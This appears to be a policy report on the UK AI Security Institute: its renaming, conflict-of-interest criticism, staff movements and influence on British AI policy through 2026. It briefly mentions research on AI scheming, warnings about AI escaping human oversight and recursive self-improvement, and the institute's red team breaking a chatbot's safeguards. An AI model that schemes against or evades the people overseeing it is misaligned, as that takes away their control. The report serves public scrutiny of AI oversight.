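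Other critics feared the loss of research on harm that involves no attacker. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, distinguishes safety, which covers harm in general, from security, which usually involves an attacker. It compares concentrating on misuse with worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane works. Models might fail in power grids or financial markets without any criminal involved. This is a good argument against an institute that studies only misuse, but the British institute did not become one. Kyle's speech, his letter and the Alignment Project all deal with dangers from the models themselves.

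The broadest criticism came nine months later, when Rachovitsa (2025), a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, argued in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain was erasing the vocabulary of AI safety. The institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". The new wording reflects a loss of interest in fairness. But Rachovitsa also wrote that the institute now focused only on security risks, which is hard to reconcile with its studies of emotional bonds, sycophancy and jobs.

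Heidy Khlaaf, who had led Trail of Bits' work with the Taskforce, was more worried about the military. By then she was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Khlaaf noted the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could make frontier AI seem ready for military use when it was not. Kyle's letter describes a more limited partnership, in which the two bodies assess scientific abilities that could have both peaceful and harmful uses, and it does not make the institute responsible for approving military systems.

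### The case that only the label changed

Kyle said he was renaming the institute because he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". In an ITN report by Brooksl, he said that since taking office he had watched the institute work on chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Hogarth likewise said the institute had focused on security from the start.

In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation agreed with ministers that the institute had always concentrated mainly on extreme risks, and said the new name achieved little. Her think tank wanted the institute to promote the use of AI instead. She had no reason to flatter ministers, so her account of the institute's past is stronger evidence than theirs. The model tests that the institute published in May 2024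 give her some support because they did not cover societal impacts, although the institute had published its study of biased careers advice three months earlier.

A new label could also have protected the work. In the weeks around the announcement, the American AI Safety Institute was facing severe staff cuts. Some American campaigners had started to describe AI safety as a matter of national security or competition with China, terms the Trump administration might accept. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying of the British change, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

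Kyle did not claim to be protecting the institute, and there is little sign that anyone in the British government wanted to close it. If the new name protected anything, it was more likely the institute's cooperation with American officials and companies. The change also went beyond wording. Hogarth was right that security had always come first, but DSIT's founding paper had also promised tests for bias, and the institute had carried some out.

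### A gesture to Washington

Meyer thought the change was part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) also describes Britain as changing its approach to align with the United States. A London Business School commentary concluded that the British government had "clearly listened to Vance". Politico found changes to the institute's website that matched themes in Vance's speech, according to Tech Brew.

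Kyle's promise to stay out of freedom of speech ruled out something the institute had not planned to test, as the subject was not among the testing areas in either the founding paper or the February 2024 list. British voters were unlikely to have worried about it, but the Trump administration often accused technology regulators of censorship and would have found the promise reassuring. Ministers were also delaying their AI bill at the time, partly because of how Trump's team might react.

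Kyle gave other reasons. He told Onwurah that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, and he told ITN that Britain had accepted most of the Paris declaration but thought it neglected national security. The institute's interest in crime also began before Trump won the November 2024 election. These points explain why ministers might have wanted a security institute eventually, but not why they announced it three days after the Paris summit and explicitly excluded bias and free speech from its work.

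Britain followed American language more closely than it followed American policy. According to Rachovitsa, the two countries proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes, and other members rejected it. The head of South Korea's institute responded to the tensions by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The United States then stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped to lead both. Kyle's warning in Munich about losing control of AI also differed greatly from Vance's message in Paris.

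The new name did not secure lasting goodwill from the White House, which in September 2026 asked American companies to delay the institute's access to new models.

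## Did ties to AI companies and safety groups compromise its independence?

No public evidence shows that an AI company got the institute to soften or hide a finding. But the companies decide how much the institute can see, which limits its independence more than anyone's previous job does. Critics had a stronger case that people worried about catastrophe shaped the Taskforce's early agenda, although ministers had their own reasons for wanting that agenda. Several people who helped set up or advise the Taskforce later took posts with AI companies, but as far as is known, the people who led its research did not.

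Critics have often conflated two accusations. One, usually called regulatory capture, is that the companies gained influence over the body examining them. The other is that a small network of people who feared an AI catastrophe, partly funded by donors from the effective altruism movement, persuaded the government to study remote dangers instead of present harms.

The AI Security Institute has accepted that conflicts of interest would matter, both in testing and in choosing which risks to test for. In its case for outside testing, it wrote that such tests often have legitimacy because of an "absence of conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to evaluate for".

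### The companies and their examiner

The Citizens (2023) called the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" in an investigation that Byline Times published before the summit. Its main examples were Paul Christiano, Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio, who had links to AI companies or their founders. It also argued that large technology companies benefit when politicians worry about a distant apocalypse, because this distracts them from the companies' present failings. It said the companies had secured their monopolies and were now "pulling up the drawbridge" behind them.

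The Citizens missed a more current link, Christiano's role as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. The trustees are supposed to protect Anthropic's public mission, not its profits, but a Taskforce adviser still had a part in governing a company that the Taskforce wanted to test.

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla, made a similar complaint about the summit in an open letter to Sunak. They objected to a "closed door event" about systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They criticised the government's guest list but did not criticise the Taskforce's tests.

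The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) made a better argument because it did not depend on anyone's past employment. It drew on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and campaign groups, and found that companies could choose which tests to allow and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. Personal ties therefore helped a testing team get access, but the same closeness to companies made the ties look suspicious.

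The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) compared the British institute's role in AI with the regulation of medicines. Drug companies often help regulators decide what a clinical trial should measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The British institute had no such power. Many evaluators also told the paper's researchers that current tests suited companies better than the public. That finding was about the whole field, so it does not prove that a company influenced any particular British test.

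When evaluators test a model over the internet, the company running it may be able to see their questions and could then train the model to do well on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust evaluators' independence or results unless the evaluators have adequate privacy. This matters for the British institute because it usually reaches closed models through the companies' systems and keeps many of its questions secret.

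Companies also had direct access to ministers, and a company with that access has little need for an ally on a testing team. According to the New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat and was a guest at a meeting of Starmer's cabinet in November 2024.

### The effective altruism network

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Some of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The movement's largest funder of AI safety work in 2023 was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

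The Citizens described Christiano as deeply embedded in the movement. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, he worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded. The center's testing team, ARC Evals, was one of the Taskforce's partners.

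David Krueger's links were mostly financial. The Citizens listed five grants from effective altruist funders, worth $2.34 million. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million, which is misleading if it suggests income, because grants of this size to an academic usually pay for students, staff and computing. But much of his research did depend on funders with a strong interest in catastrophic risk.

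The Citizens asked why the government had not chosen experts "with a different outlook". The open letter said such experts might have studied problems such as workers being fired by an algorithm, people being unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode, and the use of discredited predictive policing. Kate Bell of the TUC said "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people shaping the future of AI.

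People who wanted the government to worry less about AI made the same accusation. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) claimed that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and said followers of fringe ideologies, including effective altruism, had invented the drama. The magazine thought the government had been sensible earlier, when it believed AI was unlikely to do much harm. The open letter's signatories and spiked agreed about who had influenced ministers, but only the signatories wanted more action on present harms.

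After the summit, some of the few campaigners invited issued their own statement. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they wrote that the evidence of harm already justified compulsory transparency and testing. They acknowledged that they represented only "a limited few".

The two accusations are hard to reconcile. Many people in the network wanted AI companies to slow down, and Hogarth had asked for this in print two months before his appointment. The Citizens' theory that talk of doom helps the largest companies could still be right about regulation, since they can afford to follow strict rules that would ruin a start-up. But the Taskforce could not impose rules, and the companies spent the autumn of 2023 resisting its requests for deeper access.

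### How well the replies stand up

Hogarth's defenders could point out that very few people had the necessary skills, and that most of them worked or had worked for AI companies, or relied on grants for safety research. A rule against all such ties would have left the Taskforce with few candidates. This justifies hiring people with ties, but not keeping those ties secret.

The Taskforce also promised that all appointments would comply with DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest. DSIT did not respond when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice. Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic shares is the clearest case of the policy working. He gave up a large potential gain, as Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, according to The Star. There is no comparable public account of how DSIT handled Christiano's interests.

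The Taskforce did bring in people from outside both the companies and the network. Three of the seven members of its first advisory board were security officials. Rumman Chowdhury had worked on the ethics of machine learning, and Heidy Khlaaf, who later criticised the institute, led a partner company's work for the Taskforce. Hogarth also published an endorsement from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe. LeCun hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to a field full of "wild speculations".

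These appointments answer the charge of company influence better than the charge about the agenda. Intelligence officials had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, but they were likely to put weapons and cyberattacks ahead of unfair lending decisions. Chowdhury soon left. LeCun worked for a company that the institute would test, and Hogarth printed LeCun's praise beside that of Hassabis, Sam Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Such praise should make an examiner slightly uneasy, although the executives may simply have been polite about a prime minister's project.

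The Taskforce's critics were right that catastrophic risk dominated the summit. The Institute for Government, which was not part of the campaign, also noted complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus". But Sunak had political reasons to choose the subject, and officials from the security agencies shared some of his concerns. Krueger and Christiano probably didn't have to persuade the government to focus on it, because ministers had made safety the Taskforce's priority before announcing either of them.

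The institute's later work is partial evidence against the charge. It studied how chatbots influence their users, and the cyberattacks that looked speculative in 2023 had become a practical worry by 2026. Its researchers also criticised some of the evidence for the network's own fears. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes their argument that research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, lacks the rigour of other sciences. They wrote that they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously. People who only wanted to frighten ministers would not have published this criticism, but it also confirms that scheming was high on the researchers' list of subjects.

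In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for the government's planned AI bill. One concerned who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). In practice, ministers decided this. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit that February, and no effective altruist donor is known to have asked him to do so.

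### Where the early recruits and advisers went

| Person | Role in 2023 or 2024 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Researcher | Returned to academia and advocacy by February 2024 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director | Left the role by February 2024 and continued her other projects |
| Saffron Huang | Secondee | Research at Anthropic |
| Jade Leung | Researcher, then chief technology officer | Prime minister's AI adviser, then part-time vice-chair |
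| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Chief scientist, then a new non-profit |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Still listed by the institute in mid-2026 |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Interim director general for AI at DSIT |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | US AI Safety Institute, then the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Matt Clifford | Vice chair of the advisory board | Anthropic |

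The government does not appear to have announced what Nitarshan Rajkumar did after helping to set up the team. Yarin Gal was still a research director in February 2024.

Leung's career is important for judging the charge of company influence because she came from OpenAI and rose highest in government. She did not return to OpenAI. According to the Cabinet Office, when she gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026, she became security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

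Irving did not return to a company either. In 2026 he announced that he was leaving for family reasons, moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and starting a non-profit for alignment research. He would continue to advise the institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called working at the institute his favourite job to date.

Irving also admitted to a bias that selling shares could not have removed. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which had the best models and the most computing power. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on groupthink and his "AI lab blinders". People can bring a company's assumptions into government without wanting to help the company, though working for the government seems to have weakened Irving's.

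Christiano's career is harder to assess. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American institute, part of NIST. Press reports citing anonymous sources claimed that some NIST staff had threatened to resign because they thought his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. He returned to the Alignment Research Center in August 2026, and a month later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He was still a senior technical adviser at NIST, but was to stay out of its work on OpenAI and its model evaluations.

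DSIT never publicly answered The Citizens' question about Christiano's financial interest in OpenAI, and his later appointment makes its failure to answer look worse. None of this proves that he favoured the company in 2023.

### Clifford and Anthropic

Clifford's move to Anthropic caused the most serious political row. He had helped to design the Taskforce, represented Sunak at the summit and written Labour's AI plan. His appointment as Anthropic's managing director for international affairs became public on 2 September 2026. He would lead its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Clifford said no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

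He intended to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers that this created "a clear conflict of interest". In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the new job "a global lobbying role". She asked how the government would stop Anthropic from learning commercial secrets through ARIA, and whether any conflict was too serious to manage by having someone withdraw from decisions.

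Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from the agency's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). Stan noted in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) that the safeguards had lasted five days.

Officials had known about the job since 31 July. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah that they had assessed the conflict and agreed measures in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use information from ARIA to help the company. McDonald then let him remain as chair until 6 November under further restrictions:

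- ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnerships.
- Clifford could not use his position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the restrictions.

McDonald said he was confident in these measures but ordered a review of how his department managed conflicts. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts that are too serious to manage. The question is difficult for the government because officials had judged Clifford's conflict manageable, yet he gave up the post within a week of the public finding out about it.

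Critics objected to the Anthropic job itself as well as to the overlap. Tom Darling argued in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) that British start-ups would now have to compete with the country's "best-connected AI lobbyist", who was meant to be their champion.

ARIA does not test AI models, so the affair is not direct evidence about the institute. But *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) lists him as a member of the institute's advisory board from November 2023, with no end date. Neither Onwurah's letter nor McDonald's reply mentions that board, so they do not show whether he had left it before he agreed to join a company whose models the institute tests.

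He was also the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in February 2025, when the government signed its agreement with Anthropic on public services. There is no evidence that he had a job in mind at the time or gave the company special treatment. A record of any part he played in the agreement would help settle the matter.

Hiring Clifford did not immediately bring Anthropic and the institute closer. The company had launched Mythos 5.1 the day before the announcement without first giving it to the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

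### What the business appointment rules cover

The business appointment rules are meant to stop people from using a government job to win a private one, or from profiting from the information and contacts they gained in government. They apply to former ministers and civil servants, including special advisers, who are political appointees working for ministers. In its first progress report, the Taskforce promised that its appointees would be subject to the rules when their terms ended.

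Former ministers must ask for advice before taking any new job within two years of leaving office. Sunak did so before he became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The most senior officials also have to apply, but most other civil servants need to do so only if the job raises a particular concern, for example because they dealt with the new employer in their official work or know its competitors' secrets. The government can impose a waiting period, ban lobbying for a time or limit the work someone does in the new job.

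Until October 2025 an advisory committee called ACOBA handled the most senior cases. Labour then abolished it and divided its work between the Civil Service Commission and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards. Departments themselves decide most cases involving less senior officials. No law requires a former minister to follow the advice.

A researcher who had tested Claude for the institute and wanted to work for Anthropic would probably have to apply under the business appointment rules. An outside adviser's position is less clear, because advisory board members are not usually civil servants and their obligations may depend on their terms of appointment. Clifford's ARIA post came under a different code, for board members of public bodies. McDonald cited that code and did not mention the business appointment rules.

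The rules therefore don't suit the institute well. They are strictest for ministers and permanent officials, and they may not cover an outside adviser who is well connected in Downing Street. But a much stricter rule for researchers would make hiring harder. Someone might refuse a two-year contract if they couldn't work for the main employers in their field for another year afterwards.

### How many people leave

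The institute does not appear to publish a turnover rate or a list of where its staff go when they leave. If all of its 100 or so technical staff had two-year contracts, about 50 contracts would end each year. The true number is probably lower, because some staff have permanent jobs.

The Star reports that many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and that some describe the work as a "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they expect to leave. The institute also recruits people early in their careers. Xander Davies, who was 25 in May 2026 and leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

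AI companies are likely to hire some of these people, just as they hire from elsewhere. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. A government team could lose staff in the same way, even if none of them had favoured the companies.

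### Telling capture from ordinary job moves

Anthropic and OpenAI employ a large share of the people in the field, so staff moves between them and the institute would not be enough to prove that the companies had captured it. It would be more worrying if institute staff were much more likely than similar university researchers to join the companies they had tested, or if they left soon after producing a favourable report.

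The dates of job talks matter more than the dates of job changes. If a head of testing discussed a job with OpenAI in May and approved a report on its model in June, there would be a conflict of interest even if the talks did not lead to a job. The institute could publish how many people had withdrawn from tests because of such talks, without naming them.

Drafts would be the best evidence, because companies see findings about their own models before the public does. They have good reasons to ask the institute to remove details that could help an attacker, but they could also ask it to remove details that were merely embarrassing. A record of each request and the institute's answer would let an auditor with security clearance tell the difference. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues generally for disclosing such context, because even a rigorous evaluation can mislead people if evaluators report it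 selectively.

The published results give some reassurance, because many of them are unflattering to the companies. In May 2026, for example, The Star reported that the institute's team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, according to The Star, and favouritism would be easiest to hide in that restricted work.

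Testing the charge about the agenda requires different evidence, such as minutes of the early advisory board and a breakdown of spending by type of risk. Changes in leadership offer a rough test. Labour ministers replaced Conservatives, and a former GCHQ official ran the institute for a time. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control remained among its priorities under both, which suggests that these did not depend on a few advisers from 2023. But Irving and Leung stayed throughout, and the new ministers relied on the researchers they had inherited for advice on which risks were serious.

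## What did having researchers inside government change in policy?

The institute gave ministers technical evidence, which they used to warn businesses about cyberattacks and to support Andy Burnham's call for international rules on AI. It also affected how other governments test models. Britain still had no law on frontier AI by early December 2026.

Showing that ministers had the institute's evidence is easier than showing that they would have decided differently without it. A link between the institute's work and a policy is documented if a decision-maker named that work as a reason, plausible if the dates and content fit but the public evidence does not settle the matter, and only asserted if an observer suggests it without showing how the influence worked.

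| Event | Best evidence of the institute's influence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to businesses, April 2026 | Ministers cited its test of Claude Mythos Preview | Documented |
| Burnham's statement on human control, November 2026 | He quoted its letter and named it as a source | Documented |
| Measures on AI risk, October 2026 | It was helping to plan for accidents with AI agents | Plausible |
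| AI institutes in other countries | British advice, including a visit to Australia | Plausible |
| International AI Safety Report | Peter Kyle cited it when defending the institute's remit | Plausible |
| American plans to vet AI models | Some resemblance to the British approach | Only asserted |

### The letter to businesses

In April 2026 the institute published its test results for Mythos Preview, six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Star reported that no other government body outside the United States had access to the model for safety testing. On 15 April, in *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that the institute had found the model substantially better at cyberattacks than any it had assessed before. They asked company boards to discuss the threat at their next meeting, get the government's basic security certificate and sign up for free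 warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre.

The two ministers acknowledged that the government recommended the same steps against ordinary attacks, so the institute's evidence did not change the advice, though it did make it more urgent.

Ministers also summarised the evidence a little loosely. They wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, but the institute had put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and only for the length of the cyber tasks models could complete.

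Within a week, a test by the government's own staff gave ministers a better reason to believe Anthropic's claim that the model was too dangerous to release publicly. Ministers could have issued a warning on the company's word alone, but AI companies benefit when people think their products are powerful.

### The October measures

On 12 October the government announced a package of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The firmest was to expand its use of frontier AI to defend its own computer systems. Two pilots had already helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

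Much of the rest was still under discussion. Ministers would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services, to cover AI systems that escape human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could report near misses. Support for AI verification, meaning ways to check companies' claims about how they developed and tested a system, would follow in the coming months.

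The institute was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The institute was therefore helping to carry out the policy, but this does not show that it had prompted the policy.

The summer's incidents with AI agents are a more likely cause. One of them happened during the institute's own tests, so the institute may have influenced the measures partly through that incident.

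### The letter to the prime minister

On Sunday 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, and did not know whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement.

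They concluded that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this too. In *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Woollacott (2026) reports that they also included the institute's estimates for cyberattacks, and that the strongest models released since February were improving faster than those estimates implied.

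Burnham read two passages aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript. Burnham told the committee that humans had to remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
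- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The recent Budget had also provided £500 million for projects including testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much of this was for testing.

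Press reports made the letter look more decisive than it probably was. Woollacott wrote that Burnham had based his comments on the institute's research. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, presented Burnham's commitment to new safeguards as following the letter. But Burnham gave the committee a longer list of influences, including the institute, AI companies and other leaders.

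The dates also suggest that he had decided before the institute's letter. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter. He could hardly have planned a Cabinet committee and a diplomatic campaign overnight. The letter was more likely a public version of advice the institute had already given him, since Downing Street mentioned conversations with its staff "over recent days".

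Other events had made the subject urgent. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyberattack that Burnham thought AI tools had probably enabled. He also told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham sounded more certain than his advisers de Zoete and Burnikell, who had twice stressed how uncertain they were. He said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He also credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute, and called it "a global asset".

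### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain often helped the ten other countries with similar bodies to set them up. But Britain was not always first with the idea. The United States created its institute at the same time as Britain, around the Bletchley summit, and Singapore renamed a research centre that dated from 2022.

Australia is the best example of British influence. Jade Leung, then the British institute's chief technology officer, met government leaders there in 2025. That November Australia announced its own institute, and in May 2026 the two institutes agreed to share research findings and good practice in testing. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told The Star that the British institute had become a template for others. She had helped organise Leung's visit, so she knew the case well but also had a reason to think it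 mattered.

British influence on how other countries test models is easier to show. Several national institutes use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In June 2026 the institute released more of the software behind its tests. Since December 2025 it has also coordinated the international network of institutes, which governments agreed to form at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

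Most governments that set up institutes did so on a smaller scale than Britain. The Star reported that the British institute had £360 million in government funding, without saying over how many years, and that its American counterpart would receive about $10 million in 2026. The European Union went further than Britain by giving its AI Office, also a member of the network, the power to demand information from companies and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

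The claim about American policy is weaker. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models. According to The Star, the rules had some similarities to the British approach. But American officials had their own reasons to worry about models such as Mythos Preview, and could easily have arrived at a similar approach on their own.

### The International AI Safety Report

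The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews the evidence on advanced AI. A large group of experts wrote it under Yoshua Bengio. The institute provided the secretariat, which organised the work and supported the writers.

Kyle sent the finished report to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, on 29 January 2025 (Kyle, 2025). Less than four weeks later he wrote to her again about the institute's new name. In that letter, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published, he cited the report to support his warning about risks from the models themselves.

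At the time, critics were accusing Kyle of reducing the institute's work to security. The report gave him an international authority to cite in reply, but he might well have kept the research on loss of control without it, since the institute's own scientists were already working on it. His department had helped to produce the report, so citing it was somewhat circular, though its international group of writers makes that less of a concern.

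### No law on frontier AI

Ministers knew far more about frontier AI in 2026 than in 2023, but still had not legislated. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain responded to ChatGPT by creating an institute to monitor the risks, while the EU also chose to regulate the development of frontier models.

The Conservative minister Viscount Camrose accepted before a parliamentary committee that the government's 2023 policy paper on AI regulation had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, in tone if not in substance. He said much of the government's work since then had gone into the Taskforce, the institute and the Bletchley summit.

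Ministers have also mentioned the institute when MPs asked about compulsory rules. In October 2025 an MP asked how mandatory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied that the institute already tested models in voluntary collaboration with developers. The following April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan repeated the government's argument that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, and said the institute's role was to build an evidence base.

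These answers are the best evidence for the charge that the institute gives ministers and companies a substitute for regulation, because without the institute Narayan would have had much less to point to. But they do not show that the institute delayed the promised bill. Ministers' worries about investment and the Trump administration better explain the delay.

The government was still undecided in September 2026, when Narayan (2026) told the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He and Burnham later discussed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but these would mainly affect essential services and their suppliers, not the development of frontier models.

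In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited the institute's reliance on voluntary cooperation as a reason to legislate. It found that such cooperation did not guarantee that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act if the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety. The committee thought Britain might need measures including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new offences for misusing models and an international convention.

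The campaign group ControlAI made a simpler proposal to turn the institute into an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. Ritchie and colleagues also wanted a regulator for the most advanced AI, but one that worked from flexible principles. They warned that Britain had limited influence abroad because it lacked America's hold over the AI industry and the size of the European market. The committee also noted that most of the leading models came from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction.

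### Is the institute an inspector?

The institute is the nearest thing Britain has to an AI safety inspector. Its staff look for dangers, report them to the developer and often test the system again. But it lacks the legal right to enter premises and see records that inspectors in other industries usually have, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that the institute kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as their AI agents became more powerful, but was "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grew. One reason is that the institute's staff might lose access to a company's models if they publicly criticised it, but could seem to be protecting the company if they stayed quiet.

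Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought the institute needed a role beyond testing models before release, because it could no longer take early access for granted. It also faced competition from other public bodies and from American non-profits.

They suggested that the institute help British companies that test AI systems for customers, an industry the government thought could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute could keep improving Inspect for these companies to use and help set the standards they should meet when testing AI for critical services. The national accreditation body could then certify the companies that met those standards. They also proposed more research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

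This would make the institute less dependent on any one AI company, but it would not fully replace early access. The institute's advice is valuable partly because its staff have seen models before the public has. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warned the institute against becoming a research funder, though it was already funding research through the Alignment Project.

### What would have happened anyway?

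Burnham would probably have heard a similar warning if the institute had never existed. In September 2026, more than two months before the institute's letter, the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

Amodei acknowledged that when Anthropic talked about such risks, people accused it of hype and of seeking rules that would benefit it. The institute's scientists had no product to sell, so ministers could use them to check the companies' claims. This was more useful in April, when the institute had tested a particular model itself, than in November, when Burnham was hearing much the same thing from several people.

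Non-profits could have done some of the work. METR reached a similar estimate of how quickly models were improving, and MPs already take evidence from independent researchers. The witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) has four of them appearing first at its October hearing, before the companies and de Zoete. But non-profits lack the government's secret intelligence, and ministers might have hesitated to warn UK businesses based on an American charity's results.

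Without the institute, Britain's intelligence agencies would surely still have studied AI's use in cyberattacks and weapons. In October 2026 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke about rogue actors' interest in using AI to plan attacks and make biological weapons. But the agencies would probably have published much less than the institute, and had less reason to study political persuasion or how to align AI. The companies would also have tested their own models and found some of the flaws that the institute reported to them, though outsiders can't tell how many.

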